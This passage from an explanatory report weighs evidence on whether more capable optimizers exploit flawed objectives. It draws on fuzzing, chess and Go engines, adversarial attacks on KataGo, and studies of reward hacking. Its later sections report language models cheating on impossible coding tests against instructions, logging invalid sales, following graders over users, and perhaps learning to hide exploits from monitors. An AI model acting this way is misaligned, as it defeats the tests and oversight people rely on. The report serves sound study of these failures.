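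But the rule applies only while the searcher keeps using the same method. Security researchers who commented on the work pointed out that a better way of altering inputs can find a particular flaw with orders of magnitude less computation. Even with a single fuzzer, the rule doesn't always hold. In Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code by one measure than eight did. In libxml2, coverage unexpectedly started rising faster as the simulated number of machines grew, so extending the early trend would have underestimated what a longer search could reach.

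### Estimating what remains unfound

Böhme had earlier proposed treating software testing as a survey of species. An ecologist who has caught 30 kinds of butterfly only once each has probably missed many more kinds than one who has caught each kind dozens of times.

Suppose a blind fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs, each triggering one program behavior, and 30 of those behaviors have appeared exactly once. That means 30 inputs in 10 million triggered a behavior that no other input did, so the chance that the next input triggers a new one is about three in a million. The tester can expect a new behavior about once every 330,000 inputs.

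Ecologists also estimate how many species they have missed. If *f*₁ species have appeared once and *f*₂ have appeared twice, at least about

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

remain unseen. With 30 behaviors seen once and 10 seen twice, the estimate is 45. A tester can use numbers like these to decide whether to continue, much as the sampling methods in the last section estimate when to stop.

The estimate of the chance of a new discovery is more reliable than the estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the program also had 1,000 flaws that each showed up once in 10 trillion inputs. Together they would raise the chance of finding something new by one in ten billion, too little to notice, but 45 would be a huge underestimate of the number remaining. As with the reward models that fail only at the very top of their scores, a test can't reveal much about cases so rare that they are unlikely to appear among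 the inputs it tries. The estimate also assumes that future inputs come from the same source, so it may not hold for an attacker who uses a different fuzzer.

### Flaws that years of fuzzing missed

A fuzzer can test only the code that its *fuzz targets* reach. A fuzz target is a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. Google began using language models to write targets in 2023. According to The Hacker News (2024), the new targets reached over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and exposed 26 flaws, including one in OpenSSL, a library that most secure websites rely on.

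The OpenSSL flaw had probably been there for two decades. Google said that it "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans." The earlier inputs had no chance of reaching it, however long testing ran, but an ordinary fuzzer could once a model wrote a suitable target. Given how much testing the flaw had survived, the rule for blind sampling would have greatly overestimated how much more was needed to find it. Google also warned that running every line of a function doesn't show that the function is free of bugs, because the same line can work on one input and fail on another.

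In November 2024, Google's researchers also described Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws much as a human reviewer does, by studying source code and testing its guesses. It had found a memory error in the database program SQLite that existing fuzzing had missed. The agent needed far fewer attempts than a fuzzer because it had some idea of where programmers tend to make mistakes.

People can also find old flaws by repairing a faulty search. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a low-severity, 25-year-old OpenSSL flaw that the team found when it repaired a faulty fuzz target. Years of clean results from such a target mean very little. In an earlier campaign, the team had reported 62 flaws, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36, according to FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*. All of these accounts come from the tools' developers, who have an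 incentive to publish their successes. None gives the number of places where the tool searched and found nothing, so they don't support an estimate of how often a model finds what fuzzing missed.

Kilian and Ingram note that finding more vulnerabilities adds to the work of the maintainers who have to fix them. Designers who correct a proxy one exploit at a time would have the same problem if their AI systems found exploits faster than the designers could correct them.

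### From a crash to a strategy

A crash usually comes from an error that the programmers would recognize at once, but a flawed objective can work exactly as written. If the sorcerer's apprentice's goal were written as code that adds up the water, the code could run correctly and a fuzzer would report no fault. So the share of utilities that crash isn't an estimate of the share of objectives that reward something terrible.

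Most crashes are also useless to an attacker. Of the first thousand or so bugs that OSS-Fuzz found, 264 were potential security vulnerabilities, and an attacker would still have had to work out how to use them. In this report, an exploit has to raise the agent's score. Inputs that break a scoring program and earn full marks must be rarer than inputs that only break it, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

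Examples from evolutionary computing partly fill this gap, because those searches aimed for a high score. An evolutionary search changes its candidates at random, keeps those that score best, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects several examples. One researcher evolved programs to control the braking of landing aircraft, and scored them partly on keeping forces low in a simulator. Some programs produced forces so large that the simulator couldn't store them and recorded zero, so they got perfect scores for landings that would have destroyed the plane. In another project, researchers wanted simulated creatures that could jump, so they rewarded the greatest height a creature's center of gravity reached, and the search produced tall creatures that stood still.

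The aircraft programs exploited a software bug. The tall creatures scored well without one, because the simulator measured their height correctly but height was a poor measure of jumping. Each slightly taller body scored slightly better, so the search could reach tall bodies by small steps. These searches took little compute and had no concept of cheating or model of their designers. The collection includes these stories because they were surprising, so they are evidence that such exploits happen, but not of how often.

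All of these searches could try a very large number of candidates because each try was quick and a computer could judge the result. Testers have extended what a computer can judge with tools called sanitizers, which add checks to a program so that hidden errors become visible (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections*). An AI that writes code against a set of tests can also try many candidates quickly and have a computer judge them, but an AI that plans a company's strategy can't. Fuzzing therefore provides almost no evidence that the strategy-planning AI would find a scheme with many steps involving people who react to it.

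When each try takes little computation and software calculates the score, the evidence from fuzzing weakens the inference that a search is safe because it is crude or narrow. In 1989, random characters were enough to break a quarter of the utilities tested, and a later fuzzer produced an image starting from only the word "hello". This evidence doesn't bear on the argument that an agent with good judgment would decline to search for flaws, because a fuzzer has no judgment and its users want it to find flaws. It also doesn't refute the argument for stopping early, and the fact that each further flaw takes more computation to find supports that argument.

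However, new flaws in widely used software became hard to find only after testers had tried trillions of inputs and maintainers had fixed the flaws they found. A newly written reward or set of tests for an AI system has usually had far less testing. The flaws that are easiest to find are probably still there, so an agent that needs only one may not have to search for long.

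## Whether stronger game-playing programs play less like humans

Game-playing programs try to win, unlike fuzzers, which look for flaws. One reply to the bounded-search objection is that stronger systems move away from typical options. Games are a good test of this reply because researchers can measure how strong a program is, how many positions it examines and how often it picks the move a person would pick. Games can't test the whole edge instantiation argument, because the rules of chess and Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. With an imperfect proxy, a strange plan may score highly and still be terrible.

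### How a program comes to play an unlikely move

AlphaGo used two neural networks. Its policy network gave each possible move a probability, and its value network estimated who would win. Its developers first trained it on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used one network for both tasks and learned only from games against itself.

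Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero searches. It runs a series of simulated games from the current position. In each one it favors moves that have a high average value so far, a high probability from the network and few earlier tries. The usual formula gives each move a priority of

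*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average value of the positions the move has led to, *P* is its probability, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the number of simulations so far, and *c* sets how much the probability counts. Each simulation follows the move with the highest priority. At the end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, untried moves start at 0, and *c* is 1. The network gives its favorite move a probability of 50%, and simulations of that move average 0.1. The table shows how long the program takes to first try another move, ignoring the rest.

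| Probability of the other move | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 190 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

An option that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples to find in best-of-*n* sampling, but roughly a hundred times as many simulations in this kind of search, so a learned policy can restrict a search to familiar moves more strongly than sampling would. But if the rare move averages 0.3 once tried, nearly every later simulation goes to it, and after roughly another million it has received more simulations than the favorite. The program also tries unfamiliar moves much sooner when it is losing. If the favorite averaged −0.1 instead of 0.1, the program would first try the one-in-10,000 move after about two dozen simulations.

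In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* gives its surprising 37th move in the second game a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* interprets this as the probability that a human would play the move, and infers that the search must have valued the move very highly to overcome such a low probability. Relative to the distribution of human moves, choosing it took about 13 bits of optimization. A quantilizer that picked from the top 1% of human moves would have played it at most once in 100 tries.

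This is weaker evidence than it looks that strong optimizers move away from ordinary options, because Lee won the fourth game with the help of his own move 78, and Google DeepMind gives that move the same 1 in 10,000 chance. The number also makes both moves sound rarer than they are, because it is the probability of one particular move. If a Go position had 200 possible moves that were each this unlikely, players would choose one of them about once in every 50 such positions.

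### Fewer positions and better moves

In 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, while examining far fewer positions. They played 100 games with one minute per move, and AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, or about 4.8 million per move, while Stockfish examined 70 million per second, or about 4.2 billion per move.

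Some people disputed the conditions of the match, but the comparison of search speeds doesn't depend on who won. AlphaZero's network picked out the few moves worth examining, so if the program played moves that others wouldn't have, it wasn't because it searched more widely.

AlphaZero did most of its searching during training, which weakens any argument that critics of edge instantiation might make from its being the stronger player with the narrower search. In training, 5,000 specialized processors generated games in which AlphaZero searched before every move, and the developers adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search selected. The next search then started from better proposals. This is how a system can amortize the results of direct optimization. In the match, AlphaZero used four processors. Someone who counted only the positions examined per move would have wrongly concluded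 that Stockfish was a much more powerful optimizer.

AlphaZero started from random moves and had no human games to learn from, and its developers added random noise to its move probabilities during training so that it would try unlikely moves. It still discovered all 12 of the most popular human openings, meaning those that appear more than 100,000 times in an online database, and played each of them frequently in training. So a strong optimizer arrived at moves people already knew, at least for the first few moves of the game.

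### How often programs choose the human move

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured resemblance to human play directly, by taking positions from games on the chess website Lichess and checking whether a program chose the same move as the person had. Players on the site have an average rating of about 1525, and roughly one in ten is rated above 2000. The researchers built nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each from players rated between 1100 and 1900. They left out the first ten moves of each game (five by each player), which people often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

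The researchers tested three kinds of chess program. Limiting how many moves ahead Stockfish looks makes it weaker. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, has versions saved at different stages of training, and their ratings use an internal scale that doesn't match the one for human players. Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela, but the researchers trained it to predict human moves instead of winning moves. The table shows the group of players that each version matched best.

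| Program | Highest share of human moves matched | Rating of those players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, internal rating 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, internal rating 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, internal rating 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
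| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Stronger programs sometimes match human moves more often than weaker ones. Leela matches people more often as it gets stronger, partly because its early versions had learned little and played almost at random. Stockfish's match rate falls and then rises again as it gets stronger, and its versions at depths 11 to 15 match people almost equally often although they differ a lot in strength. The strongest version of Stockfish predicts a weak player's moves better than the other versions do.

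A later study, *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), found even less effect of strength. It tested programs on slightly longer games and divided the players into three groups by skill.

| Players | Stockfish, depth 3 | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela 1500 | Leela 3200 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 36.2% | 36.9% | 40.5% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Advanced | 38.3% | 39.8% | 44.5% | 44.3% | 54.2% |
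| Master | 40.7% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 47.8% | 53.9% |

The two versions of Leela match human moves at rates that differ by less than one percentage point in every group. Both match strong players much more often than weak ones, and among masters Leela is only about six points behind a model built to imitate people.

The programs also disagree with each other. In the 2020 tests, the strongest Leela and the deepest Stockfish chose the same move in 47% of positions, whereas Leela and the Maia trained on players rated 1900 agreed in 63%. If more optimization pushed every system toward the same extreme choice, the two strong programs should have agreed more often. Many chess positions seem to have several good moves, and which one a program picks then depends on how it was built.

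These percentages aren't a perfect test of the reply, because they treat all disagreements alike. Castling where a person would have moved a knight counts the same as playing a move nobody would think of. Edge instantiation is about the second kind of disagreement, and a program could match people half the time and still play a move like that once per game.

### Adding search to a model of human play

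If a learned policy keeps an agent among familiar options, adding search might lead it away from them, and the first evidence suggested that it does. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that giving Maia ten simulations per move lowered the rate at which it matched human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, and that further simulations had no additional effect.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, got a different result with a program called Allie. They trained it on 91 million human games to predict the next move, how long the player would think about it and who would win. It then searched in proportion to the predicted thinking time, averaging 50 simulations per move. In 7,483 online games against 2,412 people, this version's playing strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points. It was competitive even with players rated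 2500, who are in the top 0.4% on Lichess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allie's moves matched those of human players 55.9% of the time with search and 55.7% without.

A modest search can make a system play at grandmaster level without making it noticeably less human. This is probably the best evidence in chess for the critics' claim that a narrow proposal distribution keeps a search close to familiar moves. Allie learned both its proposals and its estimates of who would win from human games, and in the earlier example, the search didn't try even a one-in-100 move until about 190 simulations. But the result doesn't cover play far above the human level, and a search of millions of simulations could reach moves that 50 simulations can't.

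How humanlike a network's play is seems to depend more on what it was trained to do than on how capable it is. Monroe and colleagues trained a network on human games, and it predicted 57.1% of people's moves, the highest rate so far. When they trained the same network design on the chess program Leela's games against itself, it made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, enough to win tournaments against Stockfish.

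### Strong people and strong programs

Strong chess players match programs' moves more often than weak players do, which suggests that people become more like engines as they improve. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, used this pattern to develop a system for detecting cheating. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, starts from the principle that the wider the gap in value between the best move and the others, the more likely a strong player is to find it. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses his system, and *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) describes how it works. For each position, the system predicts the probability that a player of a given skill would choose the engine's top move. It then compares the expected number of matches with the actual number. If the probability is 50% in each of 100 positions, an honest player should match the engine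 about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. A player who matches it 70 times is four standard deviations above that, which is roughly the level at which the system flags a player.

Some differences remain even among the best players. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, compared 726,120 positions from human tournaments with games between engines. People steered toward positions with fewer reasonable moves, whereas engines kept more options open. Teams of people using several engines showed the human tendency almost as much as people playing alone. Yet the teams were stronger than the engines of 2007 and 2008 by about 120 rating points, or about 55 with everything after move 60 left out. Playing in a more human way evidently didn't make them weaker, although engines had roughly caught up with them by 2013.

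The same study found that people made larger errors when one side was well ahead, as expected if precise play matters less once a game is nearly decided. Engines that were ahead made errors of almost the same size however large their lead. But if people were rationally saving effort by stopping early, the position in which they played most accurately should have shifted when one player was rated much higher, because such a game is unequal from the start. It didn't shift, so the pattern may come from how people perceive differences in value.

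In the single-author preprint *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested whether the best players' moves agree with an engine's calculations. He took Maia-3, the human-move predictor from *Chessformer*, and trained two versions of an add-on that adjusts its predictions. One received engine scores for Maia-3's top 16 moves and the other didn't. Measured by the probability given to the moves people played, the scores improved predictions by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% for those rated above 3000. The scores helped most when Maia-3's top prediction was a mistake that the player avoided.

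Carlson reports much smaller gains for players below 2800, but most of their positions had no engine scores, so the comparison between strong and weaker players isn't fair. He also had to remove accounts that belonged to programs or to people who had broken the site's rules. These accounts made up between 76% and 98% of the raw data above 3000, and a few undetected cheats among the rest would produce the same pattern.

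His results in Go are more convincing. Search scores didn't help predict amateurs' moves, but they improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The difference between the two periods is not statistically significant. Professionals in 2014 had no superhuman program to copy, so they must have found those moves by their own calculation.

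Even the strongest chess players rarely chose a move that a model of human play would not suggest. Among players rated above 3000, the move played was in Maia-3's top 16 in 99.7% of positions, although this is a lenient test because few positions have more than 50 legal moves. Carlson connects this with older research on expertise. Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players. Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, and William Chase concluded in 1973 that experts are better mainly because they see which moves to consider. On this view, the most important improvement is in the proposal distribution, as it was for AlphaZero.

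### What people learned from the programs

Human play has also changed since AlphaGo. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It uses a superhuman program to estimate the winning chances after each move and after the program's preferred alternatives, drawing on 58 billion simulated patterns of play. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that did not appear in earlier records, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

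This is a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers say only that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies. A program also judged the quality of the moves, so "better" partly means closer to what a program would do. But it seems clear that people and programs were converging because people gave up some of their typical moves.

Other researchers have looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people could learn. According to Tang and colleagues' summary of that work, AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people already know, but people can learn it. If so, moves that are unfamiliar now may not stay unfamiliar. Players of all levels have studied move 37 since 2016, so a policy network trained on today's games would probably give similar moves a higher probability than one trained on earlier games.

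Convergence gives the critics only limited support. Game-playing programs are built to win at chess and Go, which people had already been trying to do for centuries, so more skill moves both toward the same good moves. An AI system with a flawed proxy is optimizing for something slightly different from what its designers want, so more skill could move its choices further from what they want, as it did in the hours example.

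### Moves that superhuman programs never prepared for

A program can beat every human and still play large parts of its game very badly. The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opposing program, the *adversary*, trained only to beat KataGo. In the adversary's main method, called a cyclic attack, KataGo ends up with a ring-shaped group of stones, doesn't respond when the group is threatened, and loses it.

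The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, so more search didn't solve the problem. One member of the team, an experienced Go player, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack therefore doesn't require superhuman strength, and the programs lost because they were unfamiliar with one kind of position.

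The formula for tree search may explain why ten million simulations weren't enough. The search relies on the network both to propose moves and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network gives a low probability to the moves that would save the ring, and a high value to positions where the ring is about to fall, most simulations will go elsewhere. KataGo's value estimate is a proxy for winning, even though the final result of the game is exact.

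KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training, which helped but did not fully fix the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then retrained their adversary and still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which used 4,096 simulations per move. In February 2024 the developer added more positions, including some from that adversary. Another retrained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which used 65,536 simulations per move. That win rate is lower than the original attack's against an unpatched KataGo, so the training probably narrowed the range of attacks that work. The new attacks used rings of different shapes, and the researchers describe all of them as easy for a person to handle correctly.

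Both sides of the dispute can use these results. In the exchange about diamonds and Liemonds, the critic of Turner's view said that an agent's planner would have blind spots covering the flaws in its value function only by lucky coincidence. KataGo had such a coincidence, because during its training either side could have won games by attacking a ring, but neither learned to do it reliably enough to make the other learn to defend. A system can therefore become extremely strong and still miss a flaw that it would be rewarded for finding.

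The protection ended when somebody trained a program against a fixed copy of KataGo. In self-play the opponent changes along with the player, so a promising trick may stop working before the player has mastered it. KataGo didn't learn during the attack, so any trick that worked once kept working, and the adversary could improve on it. An AI system that trains against a fixed reward model or a fixed set of tests is in much the same position as the adversary. Its developers can update the reward model or the tests, as KataGo's developer updated his program, but only after noticing the exploit.

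## Whether more capable AI systems exploit flawed objectives more often

Most AI systems have objectives less exact than winning at chess, so more capable systems might exploit the flaws in those objectives more often. Researchers have started to test this by counting how often AI systems score highly in ways their designers didn't intend, which they call *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

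### Larger agents on a simulated highway

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to control cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient, and play the video game Riverraid. Each task had a true objective and one or more flawed proxies, with nine proxies in all. They rewarded the agents only for the proxy, changed one feature of the agents at a time, and compared their scores on the proxy and the true objective.

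The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as the agents got larger. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at a particular size, because the larger agents behaved differently.

In the highway task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents merged their car into traffic, which slowed the cars behind it a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp so that the cars on the highway didn't have to slow down.

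An invented example shows why stopping increased the reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 18 meters per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 20 meters per second, so the average speed across all 20 cars rises from 18 to 19. But if the road is a kilometer long and the car waits ten minutes before driving on, the average commute rises from about 56 seconds to 80.

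Stopping a car is a simple plan, and presumably even the smallest network could have represented it. The agents also did not search when they acted, since each action came straight from the trained network. Training produced the exploit, and a larger network made this possible. This counts against the idea that a system that only applies what it has learned will stay close to the behavior its designers intended.

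Other changes had similar effects. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true score and then lowered it. Cars that could control their speed more precisely got about the same proxy score but a lower true score. An agent with better information about infections also did slightly worse on the true objective.

The results also include cases that favor the critics. Four of the nine proxies caused no harm as the agents got larger. When the researchers rewarded agents in Riverraid for surviving a long time and shooting little, larger agents flew better and scored more points in the actual game, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and let it survive without doing anything. One of the five failures is also debatable. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent brought in restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low.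 Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true objective included the political damage from restricting people before many infections were visible, but some governments might have been happy with the result.

The abrupt drops in the true score are the most worrying result, because a developer who tested only the smaller agents would have seen the proxy and the true score rise together and had no warning.

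### Counting cheats by language models

Language models that write and run code gave researchers a more realistic test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that the newest models were reward hacking on its tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reproduces some of METR's figures. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when the instructions told the model not to cheat, 70% when they told it not to reward hack, and 95% when they told it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Rogero doesn't give the number of attempts, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the model clearly kept cheating when told not to.

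Cheating is hard to count because a program that cheats and passes every test looks like a real solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making tasks that no honest program can pass. They took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4, the altered test requires 5. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any program that passed had cheated.

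The highest rate came from OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in software projects with many files. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks. On short programming puzzles with the same kind of alteration, it cheated on 2.9%. Zhong and colleagues observed that more capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although newer models from Anthropic cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. (One of the three researchers works at Anthropic.)

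These rates come from an extreme case of the hard tasks discussed earlier, in which every apparent solution is fake. A model that cheats on 76% of impossible tasks may rarely cheat on tasks it can solve.

The wording of the task strongly affected how often models cheated. On a set of impossible puzzles whose tests contradicted one another, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the instructions also asked it to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time with the strictest instructions. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. The different instructions made no statistically significant difference to the models' results on the ordinary versions of the puzzles. Even a large difference between two models' cheating rates in different tests may therefore come from the wording.

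### A model that METR couldn't measure

By 2026, cheating was common enough to interfere with measurements of capability. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as its new flagship (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). METR (2026) reported that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

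| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

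When cheating is counted as failure, as METR normally does, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol therefore had the highest cheating rate but not the highest measured capability, which seems to count against the idea that exploitation rises with capability.

But this method lowers the measured capability of any model that cheats. Suppose a model could honestly solve 55% of a set of eight-hour tasks, but cheats on 40% of them without regard to difficulty. It honestly solves 55% of the remaining tasks, or 33% of the whole set, so its time horizon appears to be less than eight hours when it is really more. METR had other reasons to think Sol was not far ahead of other models, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, but the comparison with Mythos is still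 weak evidence in either direction.

### Training, thinking time and skill

A new model is usually more skilled than the last one, has had more training on imperfect rewards, and may do more reasoning before answering. A comparison between generations can't show which of these differences changed the cheating rate, so studies that vary only one are more useful.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared models before and after the reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason at length. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The grading program checked only the answer's format, so the model could pass by summarizing an article that didn't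 exist. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

The tests covered four pairs of openly available models, each made up of a model and a version that developers had trained further. In every pair, the further-trained model exploited the settings more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. The rate of exploitation roughly quadrupled on the coding tasks and rose by 43% on the others, perhaps because much of this further training uses coding problems.

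This is the clearest evidence that training raises the rate of exploitation, but training also changes skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that some of the models without reasoning training couldn't make enough progress on the harder tasks to exploit them. They also can't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that earned rewards during training and how much came from learning to reason at length. The first explanation is the mechanism in the earlier test-tampering example.

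Other evidence fits this mechanism. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tested o3 when people's instructions conflicted with the preferences of the program grading it. The model tended to follow the grader's preferences, and did so more as training went on. He also describes a harmless case in which OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality and used a reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Training made such answers more common, and OpenAI then used some of them to train later models, which also mentioned goblins excessively. No model had to search for the error in the reward when it answered, because the training process had already found it.

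Thinking time has a much weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning levels, which for three of the models were limits of 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. All six exploited the test settings more at the high level, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also exploited at least one setting less when it reasoned more. Two Claude models recorded invalid sales less often with more reasoning, while o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded them more often. The two Claude models' rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning.

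Mixed results make sense if reasoning gives a model more chances both to think of an exploit and to notice that the user doesn't want it. On Turner's account, an agent that cares about the task itself, like value-child, would mostly use reasoning to notice unwanted exploits, while one that cares only about its score would mostly use it to find them.

Letting a model try again is another way to give it more search. Zhong and colleagues compared a single submission with up to ten, where the model learned after each failure which tests it had failed. Averaged over all their models, the cheating rate on one set of impossible SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. If each submission had been an independent draw with a 33% chance of cheating, ten would have raised the rate to about 98%. A model's inclination to cheat on a task therefore seems to be mostly settled before the extra attempts. This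 is fairly good evidence for the critics' view that what a system has learned matters more than how long it searches, but it also means that a short search gives little protection against a model that has learned to cheat.

Evidence about skill is the hardest to interpret because no study here changes skill alone. Pan and colleagues came closest by enlarging the network while keeping the reward the same, but a larger network trained on a flawed reward also learns the flaws better. Comparisons between existing language models have produced conflicting results. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that more capable models usually exploit more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except among Claude models. The SpecBench benchmark instead found that more capable models exploit less. Rogero concludes that the evidence on frequency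 is mixed but that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits.

The exceptions differ by company, so developers' training choices may affect the rate of exploitation more than capability does. Company rankings also vary by test. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

### Generations that cheat less

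If training can raise the rate of exploitation, better training should be able to lower it. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that handled only the particular cases in a test, partly because training had rewarded this. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 are more capable than Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less on ImpossibleBench, which is a counterexample to the claim that more capable systems must exploit more. Zhong and colleagues don't test what caused the improvement, but a plausible explanation is that Anthropic corrected some of the rewards involved.

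The improvement doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Rogero cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. A low rate in one test is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. The finding doesn't show that the rate went back up, because Rogero doesn't report anyone running Sonnet 3.7 on the same tasks under the same conditions.

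Developers can reduce exploitation by fixing the tests and rewards that models exploit, which Rogero says sources generally agree helps. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, telling a model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model then gets no practice at disobeying instructions, and its developers still find out where the reward is weak. Rogero notes that this method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

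Penalizing the model whenever its written reasoning mentions an exploit is riskier, because it can lead the model to hide its intentions and keep exploiting the reward. A falling rate might then mean only that the cheating has become harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues found that language models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Suppose a model cheats on half its tasks and a monitor catches 65% of the cheats, so developers measure a rate of about 33%. If the next model cheats just as often but more subtly, and the monitor catches 42%, the measured rate falls to 21%.

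ImpossibleBench's cheating rates don't depend on a monitor noticing, since any pass is a cheat, whereas METR has to detect cheating. METR considers Sol's fairly open misbehavior a good sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse problems, and says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

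Giving models an alternative to cheating can also lower the rate. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' setting with the empty file, telling models they could skip tasks they couldn't solve brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. A satisficer would behave like this, because it needs only one acceptable option. Many of the models seem to have cheated mainly when their instructions left them no honest way to finish.

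### Consistent errors and random errors

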